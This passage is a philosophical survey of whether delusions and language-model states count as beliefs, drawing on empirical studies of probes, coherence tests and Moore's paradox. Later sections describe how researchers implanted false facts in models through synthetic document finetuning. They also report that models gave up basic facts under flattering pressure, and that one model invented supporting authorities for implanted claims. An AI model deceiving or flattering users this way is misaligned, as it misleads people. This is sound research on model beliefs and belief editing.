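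People can also feel discomfort at contradictions in things they don't believe. A novelist who notices she has killed the same character twice may be dismayed and invent a twin brother to explain the second death. Ganapini could answer that the novelist is repairing a story, while the woman with Capgras delusion was trying to fit her claim to what she knew about her actual son. This seems right, but we then have to judge whether a patient is defending a claim about the real world or elaborating a story, which is close to the original question.

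### Whether ordinary people think that patients believe their delusions

Philosophers have often assumed that ordinary people hesitate to say someone believes a delusion if he doesn't act on it. Rose, Buckwalter and Turri (2014), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Actions*, tested this in five online experiments with people in the United States. In the first, 121 participants read about Don, who tells everyone after a brain injury that an impostor has replaced his wife, Katherine. In one version he still eats, sleeps and goes to the cinema with her, while in the other he refuses to. Whichever version they read, at least 90% of participants said that Don believes, or "at least on some level" thinks, that Katherine is an impostor.

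The second experiment, with 202 participants, varied how often Don says it. He always goes on living with Katherine as before. Participants rated one statement each on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree), and the average ratings were as follows:

| Statement | Don says it once | Don says it every day |
|---|---|---|
| Don thinks that Katherine is an impostor | 0.19 | 1.50 |
| Don believes that Katherine is an impostor | −0.76 | 1.54 |
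| Don thinks that Katherine is his wife | 1.40 | 0.68 |
| Don believes that Katherine is his wife | 0.88 | −0.35 |

So repeating the claim made a large difference and outweighed everything Don does with Katherine. People also tended to agree that the Don who repeats it thinks both that she is an impostor and that she is his wife. In the third experiment, 55 people rated both statements and on average still agreed with both when the statements used the word "thinks".

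Rose and colleagues conclude that Capgras delusions are stereotypical beliefs by ordinary standards, but the fourth experiment makes this doubtful. When 137 people were offered a choice between belief and imagination, 90% preferred "at least on some level thinks" to "is just imagining", but only 63% preferred "actually believes" to "just imagines". If Don's delusion were a stereotypical belief, we would not expect over a third of participants to say he just imagines it.

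In the last experiment, 120 people read about a man who tells his boss that he is a foreign spy. When he had a psychiatric disorder and said it every day, the average rating for "believes" was 5.43 out of 7. When he had a passion for mystery novels instead, it was 4.27, close to the middle of the scale. So people seem to consider more than how often someone says something. Response times were similar in both cases, which Rose and colleagues take as evidence that people were not reluctant to attribute beliefs to the man with the disorder.

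In *Behavioral Circumscription and the Folk Psychology of Belief*, Rose, Machery and colleagues gave a version of Don's story to 5,788 people in 22 countries. Among those who passed a comprehension check, 91% said that Don believes Katherine is an impostor if he avoids her, and 80% said so if he lives with her as before. In 24 of the 26 samples, a clear majority attributed the belief to Don even when he does not act on it. The exceptions were Iran, where people were evenly divided, and Guangzhou in China, where the majority was too small to be statistically significant.

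Rose and colleagues suggest that people everywhere look first at what someone sincerely says, and consult the rest of his behaviour only if he says nothing or may be insincere. But Don's behaviour lowered the rate of "believes" answers by 11 percentage points overall and by 34 in Guangzhou, so some people evidently don't follow this rule and do give weight to actions. Participants had to choose between "believes" and "does not believe", so nobody could say that Don partly believes it.

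These results count against any philosopher who appeals to the ordinary concept of belief to defend a strict requirement that beliefs guide action. They can't show what state Don is in, since people can be wrong about how to classify something, as they were when they called whales fish. Currie would expect these results, because on his account Don sincerely but wrongly says that he believes his delusion, and his listeners take him at his word. Rose and colleagues accept that scientists may study the processes behind delusions without relying on the everyday concept, and that philosophers may argue for changing it.

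### Whether the dispute is only about a word

One way to find out whether Bortolotti and Schwitzgebel disagree only about the word "belief" is to describe the patient without using it. Suppose they agreed on everything that the patient who eats the food tends to say, do and feel. If Bortolotti still said that the patient believes the food is poisoned, and Schwitzgebel said that the patient only partly believes it, their disagreement would be mostly about how to use the word.

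The accounts would still disagree about other things if they applied the same standard of belief. Currie thinks that a Capgras patient produces the idea of an impostor without noticing, which could be false whatever "belief" means. Frankish expects a patient to stop talking about poison once she no longer has a motive for it, and a doctor could check whether she stops.

López-Silva and colleagues report a view that Wilkinson defended in 2020, on which calling something a delusion expresses a negative evaluation of it, much as calling an act wrong does. Others have taken a similar view of attributing beliefs. If these views are right, people who agree on all the facts about a patient could still have a real disagreement, as they might about whether a lie was wrong. The view is more plausible for "delusion" than for "belief", since someone who says that Sydney thinks there is beer in the fridge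 doesn't seem to be evaluating her.

### A narrow or a broad concept of belief

Once the facts are settled, the remaining question is how broadly to use the word "belief", and Bortolotti and Miyazono describe two options. On a narrow concept, only states that respond well to evidence and guide action well are beliefs, and philosophers need another term for states that do these things less well. On a broad concept, those weaker states are also beliefs, unless they have no effect on behaviour or no sensitivity to evidence at all.

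If someone believes something in the narrow sense, we can infer what she will probably do and what would change her mind. The broad concept also includes prejudices and superstitions, but we can infer less from calling something a belief in that sense. Neither concept is correct for every purpose, just as a cucumber is a fruit to a botanist and a vegetable to a cook.

López-Silva and colleagues argue that it matters for explanation what kind of state a delusion is. If delusions are beliefs, researchers should study how people form and revise beliefs, and if they are imaginings, how imagination breaks down. Porcher doubts that everyday categories like these can explain delusions. Who is right may depend on how narrow the concept of belief is. States that fit a narrow concept might share a mechanism, but a broad concept probably includes states that arise in several ways, so learning that a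 delusion is a belief in the broad sense tells a researcher little about which processes to study.

López-Silva and colleagues similarly suggest that a therapist might discuss the evidence with a patient who has a belief, but use other methods, such as gradual desensitisation, for something more like an illusion. However, a belief in the broad sense may hardly respond to evidence, so the therapist mainly needs to know whether this particular patient's conviction changes when he gets new evidence, and she can find out by trying. Whether staff call a delusion a belief could still affect how they treat patients. A frightened man who is told that he doesn't really believe he is in danger may reasonably feel that nobody is taking him seriously, and this is a reason to use the broad concept on the ward.

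Responsibility is the hardest of the three. The landlord who turned away a tenant because of her race acted on an irrational belief, and few people would excuse him for it. López-Silva and colleagues warn that unless we clearly distinguish delusions from such beliefs, we may excuse racists as ill or treat delusions as trivial. The word "belief" can't mark this distinction, since the broad concept covers both.

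If a man who says his wife is a dangerous impostor hits her, a court needs to know whether the delusion led him to do it and whether he could correct it. The court could conclude that he believed she was an impostor and still not know whether to hold him responsible. Similarly, if a patient says she is dead and refuses food, her doctor has to find out whether she can understand and weigh the consequences of not eating.

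## Tests of coherence, evidence and action in language models

Researchers have begun to test language models for much the same features that are disputed in delusions. A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the words "New Orleans is in", it assigns a probability to each word that could come next, and a good model assigns a high probability to "Louisiana". To produce a reply, the program picks a likely word, adds it to the text and predicts again. Developers first train the model to predict an enormous amount of writing, then usually train it further to give answers that people rate highly.

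Some critics say that a system built to predict words can't have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it reaches that goal. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet people came to track the truth about some things along the way. Keeping track of which sentences are true might likewise help a model predict text.

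Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone will show whether this happens. Researchers can measure a person's confidence by offering her bets, but they can't pay a model its winnings, and it is unclear whether it would care about money. But it is much easier to look inside a model than inside a brain. As a model processes text, each stage of the computation, called a layer, produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a separate classifier that researchers train on these activations, for example to tell whether the sentence that produced them was true. This is a bit like telling from a brain scan whether someone believes the sentence she is reading. Steering means altering the activations while the model runs to see whether its output changes.

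### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

A probe that separates true sentences from false ones has not necessarily found anything like a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy.* The probe's readings should mostly be right about things the model ought to get right, such as that Paris is in France. Otherwise they could not help to explain why the model performs so well.
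- *Coherence.* The readings should fit together. If the model represents "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should do the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup" and the opposite for the negation.
- *Uniformity.* The same probe should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- *Use.* The model should rely on the representation when it produces text. Suppose that it recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers steer its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it then recommends a newspaper, it was probably using that representation.

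No single condition is enough to identify a belief in a language model. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested a probing method that Azaria and Mitchell had developed using accuracy alone. The original sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve. The probe had apparently learned a property that correlated with truth in the original sentences. A method by Burns and colleagues, which relied mainly on coherence, failed similarly. Many properties besides truth meet the coherence condition, such as being what most Westerners believe.

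On Herrmann and Levinstein's list, coherence roughly matches integration, and use roughly matches action guidance. But nothing on the list matches evidence responsiveness, because they leave open how a model's beliefs should change over time. They also admit that they included uniformity partly for researchers' convenience. A model that tracked the truth about cities in one way and about numbers in another might still have beliefs, but they would be hard to find.

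### What probes have found

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four conditions on models that predict each word from the words before it, as chatbots normally do. They trained linear probes, which compute weighted sums of activations, on the main stream of activations and on single attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the directions the probes found reliably changed the models' behavior. Coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on diverse data found directions that held across subjects, and the results were especially encouraging for single heads.

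This is a clear improvement on the probes of 2023. However, those probes failed most obviously on coherence, which still has the weakest result of the four conditions. The uniformity result also depends on training the probe on many subjects at once. It shows that a common direction exists, but a probe trained only on sentences about cities might not find it.

A model can also contain information that its answer does not reflect. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe on layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a fairly small Meta model, that distinguished unambiguous truths from lies with 94% accuracy. In later layers the information was lost or no longer in a form a linear probe could read. When a model gives a wrong answer, the correct one may therefore have been available earlier in the computation.

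Steering gives better evidence that a model uses such information. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) examined when models retract a wrong answer they have just given. Steering a model towards disbelieving its answer made it more likely to continue writing, produce information to check the answer against, such as a person's birthplace, and then retract the answer.

Failing to find a representation shows less than finding one, because the result depends heavily on the probe. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares two kinds of probe for predicting the final answers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, on a multiple-choice test. A linear probe was right 32% of the time, but an attention probe, which can combine activations from many points in the text, was right 88% of the time. The attention probe was probably detecting information already in the activations rather than computing the answers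 itself, because when the researchers trained the same kind of probe on random labels, it did no better than chance.

### Inferring a belief from sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) instead looked only at outputs. They asked whether attributing a belief to a model helps predict what it will do, as interpretationists require. They tested nine models, namely DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, three sizes of Gemma 3 (4B, 12B and 27B), and GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra.

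Each model judged 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. Each case came with 16 separate questions. Three asked how likely something was, such as the patient having the disease, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

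If the model has a degree of belief about the patient, one number should account for all 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder call this number *z* and let it range from 0 to 1. For each yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

log-odds of saying yes = α + β × log-odds of *z*, with β greater than 0.

The log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is zero when *p* is one half. Because β must be positive, a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. α and β determine the threshold, the value of *z* at which yes and no are equally likely. Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β from one set of cases. For new cases, they inferred *z* from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

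For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one made no detectable difference. In the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined, so these models' reports agreed well with their decisions.

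### Framing effects and branched reasoning

People often decide differently when a choice is reworded, and earlier studies found that language models do too. Smolin and Wilder tested this with decisions that differed only in framing. Suppose a bet wins 2 points if a patient has a disease and loses 1 point if not. If the probability of disease is *p*, the expected gain is 2*p* − (1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above one third. So a model that maximizes expected points should accept the bet in exactly the cases where it would say yes when instructed to "say yes if the probability is above 33.3%". It should also say yes in the same cases if a missed diagnosis is treated as twice as bad as a false alarm. Other versions had thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

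In Smolin and Wilder's examples, the thresholds of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B shifted with the wording. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would accept a bet. These effects were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model tested. Reluctance to bet is not necessarily incoherent, since a cautious person may also refuse a bet that is slightly in her favour.

A harder test was to learn the pattern from two framings in two subject areas and predict answers to the third framing in the third area. For the most capable models, the predictions explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. Their answers seem to depend on an estimate of how likely the thing is, and only a little on how the question is framed. This is good evidence of coherence within a narrow range of one-off decisions, though a spreadsheet that calculated each patient's risk and compared it with the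 threshold would do at least as well.

Even a coherent model may give a different estimate each time it is asked. Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and this chain varies partly by chance. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five times, and sampled several independent estimates of the probability from the end of each chain. About half of the variation in a model's estimates for a case depended on the chain. Answers from the same chain also predicted decisions better than answers from a different chain, though both helped.

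The model is like a doctor who considers the same patient on five mornings, each time with no memory of the other mornings, and reaches a somewhat different view each time. One might say that the model has a general leaning and that each conversation has a more definite belief. Smolin and Wilder did not branch the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Terra, so the strongest models' estimates may vary less.

### Moore's paradox and the gap between assertion and belief

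When a person sincerely asserts something, listeners usually infer that she believes it. The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out in 1942 how closely assertion and belief are connected. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, since it can rain without the speaker knowing. But asserting it would be absurd, because a speaker who says that it is raining presents herself as believing it.

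Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether language models grasp this connection. They used eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, along with Claude Haiku 5.5. The models read 200 sentences of Moore's type, attributed to a woman called Robin, and judged whether they made sense. Overall, the models rated these sentences as worse than ordinary ones but better than outright contradictions, as people do.

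The models' answers depended heavily on the situation and little on the wording. If Robin is reading "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet, she can sensibly add that she doesn't believe it. With reasoning switched on, the models accepted the combination 53 percentage points more often when she was reading the statement aloud than when she was asserting it. Acceptance of an ordinary sentence rose by only 6 points, so the models were not responding only to a familiar string of words.

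Zheng and colleagues then asked whether the models reached these judgements by thinking about Robin's state of mind. They described her in 12 different states and asked each model what she might say in each. Separately, they gave the model her words and asked which states she might be in. The two sets of answers ought to match. In one state, Robin has engineering evidence that a glass walkway is safe but still believes it is unsafe. Most of the models answered that she would say it was *not* safe, which follows the rule that one should assert only what one believes. They ruled out her saying "It is safe, but I don't believe that". But when given that sentence, many of the same models answered that she might be in this state.

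Such mismatches became more common with reasoning switched on. The models then allowed Moore's sentence in between 27% and 58% of the states in which they had answered that Robin would not utter it, depending on the model family. Their written reasoning suggests this happened because they tended to recall the paradox and apply a rule about it. Claude Haiku 5.5 and the Qwen models named Moore in more than 89% of their reasoning on the earlier tests. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers.

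People might also answer inconsistently if asked the question both ways round. All of the sentences were Robin's, so a model could understand perfectly how assertion commits *her* to a belief without having any belief behind its own assertions, just as a young child can believe that it is raining without understanding Moore's paradox.

### Whether models act on what they assert

Comparing what models say with what they choose is a more direct way to look for a gap. Smolin and Wilder cite a 2025 paper by Pal and colleagues, who found that the confidence models express does not align with their actions. Smolin and Wilder's own results suggest that this mismatch is smaller in more capable models, at least for simple decisions.

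A model may be less reliable about its reasons. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options that differed by degree in several respects, and asked them which respect had mattered most. The choices followed a predictable pattern, but the models had only limited ability to report what drove them to choose. They misdescribed their reasons, as people often do. The patient who eats the food she calls poisoned fails differently, because she acts against what she says about the food.

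*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that training on one kind of statement can change a model's behaviour elsewhere. The researchers trained ten open-weight models only on brief reactions written from the point of view of someone with a particular core belief, such as that they are incapable or worthless. The models came from three families and had 1.7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). After training, their answers to a questionnaire designed by clinicians shifted towards the trained belief by 14 to 24 percentage points.

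The models trained on reactions of incapability also answered "I don't know" three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief, even though they could answer the questions correctly. Those trained on reactions of worthlessness less often stated a need of their own. This looks like a conviction affecting conduct, though the models might equally have learned to consistently play a character who behaves this way.

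### How researchers implanted false facts

Neither explanation is easy to test with beliefs a model already has, because nobody knows exactly what produced those beliefs. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by implanting false claims in models and checking how deeply they took hold. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and covered 24 claims. One was that cakes should be baked at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

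Slocum and colleagues used a method they called synthetic document finetuning. For each claim, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true, including background and consequences. Another language model then wrote many documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers trained the model under study on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts. Without the web texts and a special tag on the invented documents, it tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

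They compared it with two quicker methods. One was to put the claim in the model's instructions, using the most persuasive of 20 versions. The other was AlphaEdit, which directly changes the parts of a model that link a subject to a fact. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often changing one consequence of a claim but not the others.

Slocum and colleagues measured generality by testing whether the claim affected tasks that never mentioned it. They asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Hotter ovens wear out sooner, so the claim should change the spending estimate too. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth. Both document training and instructions usually led the model to apply the claim in all these tasks, except when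 it was blatantly false. A claim about gravity even affected estimates of astronomers' chances of finding planets around other stars.

### Robustness and internal representation

Slocum and colleagues challenged claims that a model had received either in its instructions or through training on documents. In one test, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim. In a third, a second model argued against the claim for four turns and pointed out contradictions. The model often abandoned claims it had received only in its instructions but mostly kept those implanted by documents, and the trained model sometimes tried to persuade its opponent.

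The comparison is slightly unfair to instructions, because a model told to ignore what it has learned may drop an instructed claim only to follow the newer instruction. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports an attempt to combine the two methods by training a model on documents that match a list of facts in its instructions. This worked better than instructions alone, but the model still abandoned the claims when repeatedly challenged. Models trained on a single fact resisted challenges better, though they had also seen 10,000 documents about it, compared with 200 to 500 per fact for the combined method.

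Longer reasoning also made almost no difference to whether a model kept to implanted claims. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B and had it reason at different lengths, up to about 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words), while urging it to look for contradictions. In one case the model noted that 350°F was common advice for cakes but still chose the implanted figure of 450°F.

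The model had been given a great deal of evidence for the claim, so its resistance to this kind of challenge differs from a delusion's resistance to evidence, though the two may look alike. Someone who had read thousands of articles agreeing that cakes bake at 450°F could reasonably trust them over one stranger's arguments.

Slocum and colleagues then tested whether the model represented the implanted claims as true. They trained a standard truth probe on 200 general-knowledge questions and applied it to those claims. The probe generally classed the false claim as true and the fact it replaced as false, except for the most blatant falsehoods. It did the same for claims that the model had only received in its instructions, so passing this test does not guarantee that the model will maintain a claim when challenged.

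They therefore designed a harder test. They put 20 false and 20 true claims into a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 claims that they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate truths from falsehoods on 59 of these topics and tried it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. The results for document training depended on how plausible the claim was:

| Kind of false claim | Example | Could the harder probe detect it? |
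|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly |
| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Mostly |

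A detectable difference does not show that the model disbelieves a claim. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected that. But the probe also relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may represent some implanted claims a little like suppositions. Currie's account of delusions would suggest looking for this kind of difference.

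The blatant falsehoods also affected the model's behaviour unevenly. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The teacher with the careless definition of a prime number was in a similar position when a pupil asked about the number 1.

### Well-established facts under pressure

Implanted claims can survive a debate, and Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) found in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* that facts that appear throughout the training data are no safer. Ganapini is the philosopher who requires believers to deal with contradictions they notice. She and her colleagues tried to get models to give up five facts: that the earth is round, that 2 + 2 = 4, that evolution is true, that the moon landings happened and that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

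Sokol and colleagues chose most of these beliefs because many others depend on them. Someone who stopped believing in the moon landings would also have to stop trusting many historians, scientists and institutions, whereas someone who learns that a friend has moved house has little else to revise. They think that a core belief should be protected even when the believer can't answer an argument against it. For example, most people who can't refute a sceptic about the external world still believe that they have hands.

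Researchers tested eight models in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and eight successors in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each conversation followed the same script of 20 challenges, none of which offered evidence against the fact being challenged. Some appealed to friendship and trust. Others pressed the model to concede that its convictions were only patterns in its training data, and then argued that it could not be sure of the fact.

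Every model eventually gave way, and the October models usually did so within three to eight turns. Some February models resisted the appeals to friendship and rejected the premises of the arguments, but yielded to the more philosophical challenges. DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2 agreed that the earth was flat after the user asked it to be vulnerable and stop hiding behind its training data. GPT-4o went further and described a sun that moves above a flat plain like a lamp across a ceiling.

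The test was strict, however. Sokol and colleagues ran each script five times and counted a turn as a failure if the model gave way in any of the five runs, so a model had up to 100 opportunities to fail on each fact. Suspending judgement also counted as giving way, even if the model never endorsed the falsehood. They add that no model, when it gave way, kept the fact while admitting that it could not answer the argument. But this follows from their definition, since a model that kept the fact would not have given way.

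The researchers did not test people with the same script, so it is unclear how much better people would do. A person worn down by 20 rounds might say "fine, it's flat" to end the conversation. The researchers excluded answers that were openly hypothetical or accommodating, but a model could be playing along without indicating it, and GPT-4o's description of the sun reads much like a story. To test for this, they suggest using probes to check whether the model's internal representation of the fact changes when its answer does.

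Together with the findings on implanted claims, these results suggest that how firmly a model holds a claim does not depend simply on how good the evidence is. Llama 3.3 mostly kept its false claims through four turns of relevant objections, while other models gave up the claim that the earth is round without being given any evidence against it. The two studies used different models and conversations of different lengths, which may explain part of the contrast. It would be informative to test Llama's beliefs about cakes and the earth over the same 20 turns.

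## Whether the criteria used for delusions settle the case of language models

Language models contradict themselves, give up well-supported claims under pressure and sometimes misreport why they chose something. Delusions have similar faults, and many philosophers still count them as beliefs. It is therefore tempting to argue as follows:

1. Delusions are beliefs, although they are badly integrated, resist evidence and sometimes leave behaviour unchanged.
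2. Some states of language models have similar faults.
3. Therefore, those states are beliefs.

Listing a language model's faults doesn't show whether it fails to meet norms of rationality or isn't subject to them at all. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, call the first irrational and the second *arational*. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, while a toaster is arational.

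A more modest argument works better:

1. If a fault prevented every state that had it from being a belief, no human belief would have that fault.
2. Some human beliefs have it.
3. Therefore, the fault alone does not show that a model's state is not a belief.

Bortolotti's double-standards objection, applied to language models, is a reply to critics who think a model can't believe anything because it agrees with a claim in one conversation and with the opposite claim in the next. Even anti-doxasticists can accept the argument, as long as they think superstitions and prejudices are beliefs. But models might still lack something else that belief requires. Smolin and Wilder, who predicted many of a model's decisions by attributing a degree of belief to it, accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the model believes anything.

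Some machine-learning researchers speak of delusions in models, but they mean something much simpler. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, call a wrong answer a delusion if the model is more confident in it than it is, on average, in its correct answers. The share of errors that qualify depends heavily on how one measures confidence. For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of trivia questions, it was 20% when they measured how consistently the model repeated its answer, and up to 69% when they asked the model how confident it was. Models were also more likely to stand by these errors when asked to reconsider. But by this definition, someone who is very sure that Toronto is the capital of Canada is deluded, even though he has only made a confident mistake.

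### Why deluded people get the benefit of the doubt

Suppose again that a man says an impostor has replaced his wife but does not look for his real wife. Doxasticists can still count his delusion as a belief despite his inaction, partly because he clearly has thousands of ordinary beliefs, such as that the kettle is hot. The only doubt is whether the delusion is also a belief. Whether a language model has *any* beliefs is disputed.

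A model whose answers mostly fitted together would have something like the man's background. Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* describes asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025 which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The model answered iron, then counted along the row and concluded that the answer was cobalt. Schwitzgebel thought models of that time were too inconsistent to believe anything about such matters, though they were very stable on common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France. More capable models tend to be more coherent, so the background is probably larger now. It may also be fragile, since Sokol and colleagues talked every model they tested out of a very basic fact.

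Doxasticists also excuse a patient's inaction when something identifiable interferes, such as depression. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, make a similar allowance for models. They distinguish a system's competence from its performance on a task, which can suffer for unrelated reasons, as when a student who knows the answer misreads the question. Researchers can also rerun a conversation with a model and change one thing, which nobody can do with a patient. But it is hard to decide what counts as interference. When a man's depression lifts, we see what he does in his normal state, but a language model has no normal prompt. If it affirms a claim when asked plainly and denies it when told to look for errors, either request might be interfering.

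A patient's sincere statement is evidence of belief because people usually say what they think. Cappelen and Dever, whose work Millière and Buckner discuss, make a similar argument about models. They argue that we naturally say a model answers questions, and that answering a question involves beliefs and intentions, so if we are right to say that a model answers questions, we are also right to attribute beliefs and intentions to it. However, people also say that a cash machine told them their balance, without concluding that the machine has beliefs.

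Developers can also train a model to sound convinced. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* reports an experiment in which the original model, when it went along with a false claim in its instructions, almost always named the instructions as the source. After training on documents that took such claims for granted, it often stated them as its own knowledge, and in one case it invented supporting authorities and dismissed the truth as outdated. When the researchers then rewarded it for acting on the claims without mentioning the instructions, it mentioned the instructions even less. They warn that this reward makes their measure of belief harder to trust. Nobody had trained LU to say that she was dead, so her avowal is stronger evidence of belief than a model's.

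### Whether truth can be a model's standard

Miyazono counts delusions as beliefs for another reason. He argues that a delusion works badly but still has the proper function of a belief. Hofweber and colleagues ask the closely related question of whether any of a language model's states have truth as a standard of correctness, as beliefs do and imaginings do not.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model which has only learned to predict text has no beliefs, because its states are correct insofar as they help it predict. It might build an accurate picture of the world, but a false picture would be no worse if it predicted the text equally well. Further training can change this. When people rate a model's answers partly for truthfulness, the training favours internal states that lead to true answers, and truth can become part of what those states are for. They think that connecting the model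 to a camera, or training it on text selected for its truth, could have the same effect.

They also mention the objection that raters can reward only what they *believe* to be true. But teachers, too, can mark only by what they believe, and their pupils still acquire beliefs. A bigger problem is that raters also reward answers for being helpful, concise or elegant. If raters prefer flattering answers to true ones, it is unclear whether the function of the model's resulting states is to be true.

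Herrmann and Levinstein's comparison with evolution suggests that the argument about text prediction may also exclude too much. If truth can be the standard for human beliefs even though evolution favored it only as a means to survival, it might also be the standard for a model's states even though training favored it only as a means to predicting text.

Hofweber and colleagues also propose a measure of how strongly a model believes a claim *p*. It uses the probabilities of the model's possible replies to the question "Is it the case that *p*?":

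credence in *p* = A / (A + D)

On this measure, a model's credence is A / (A + D), where A is the total probability of replies that assent, such as "yes" or "indeed", and D is the total for replies that dissent. If a model gives 60% to assent, 20% to dissent and 20% to evasive replies, its credence is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. The measure's proponents accept that it won't work for a model that can lie. It is also hard to apply to a model that assents in one setting and dissents in another, just as a confidence of 0.5 misdescribed the teacher who defined prime numbers carelessly.

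### Belief without consciousness

The man who calls his wife an impostor may also *feel* sure of it. Clutton defines belief by a disposition to feel assent, so on that account a model could have beliefs only if it were conscious. Schwitzgebel counts feelings as only one part of a belief's dispositional profile, so a system without consciousness could have much of the profile but would be at best an in-between believer.

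Schwitzgebel expects that people will disagree for a long time about which machines are conscious. He therefore suggests a second term, "belief\*", for the profile without the feelings. Roughly, a model believes\* that Paris is the capital of France if it meets these conditions:

- It consistently says so when asked.
- It often relies on the claim in other answers where the claim is relevant.
- It rarely says anything that conflicts with the claim or professes ignorance about it.
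- It usually draws the obvious conclusions when they matter to its answer.
- It keeps these tendencies unless it receives new evidence.

A robot in a hospital could have beliefs\* too. If someone secretly moved the pills and the robot went to the drawer where it had left them, we would naturally say it thought they were still there. Schwitzgebel predicts that people will drop the asterisk because it is awkward to say, and that "belief" will eventually mean belief\*.

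Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, reply that most theories of belief do not require a believer to be conscious. They say that if advanced aliens contacted us, we could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs while being unsure whether they were conscious. Schwitzgebel could answer that we would know only that the aliens had beliefs\*, or that we would be tacitly assuming they felt something. Both sides could agree about everything a non-conscious robot would do, so their disagreement seems to be largely about how to use the word "belief".

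One could also argue that a model can have beliefs without the feelings that usually accompany them, just as doxasticists argue that a depressed patient can believe a delusion without acting on it. But the patient may still be disposed to act, and would do so once the depression lifted. If a model is not conscious, it has no disposition to feel surprise or conviction, even under better conditions.

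*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends attributing undemanding states such as beliefs to language models. It compares the models to animals, whose beliefs need not be exactly like ours. This fits well with Bortolotti's minimal conditions, which a dog can meet. However, a dog that believes there is a squirrel in the tree also wants to catch it, and it is less clear what a language model wants.

### Whose belief it would be

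*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) concludes that language models represent the world, but leaves open whether they have the goals and plans that beliefs normally work with. One of its main examples is Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers used a probe to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they altered the activations for a square, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. This is good evidence that the model used a representation of the board, but not that it had the goal of winning.

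Goldstein and Levinstein think that instability is potentially the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs and desires. A slight change in the wording of a question can make a model behave very differently, so it is hard to see the model as pursuing one goal. They suggest that each conversation may produce a separate agent, so that an agent playing chess in one conversation has no interest in the poem an agent wrote in another. Alternatively, they suggest, the model may have a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it does not believe.

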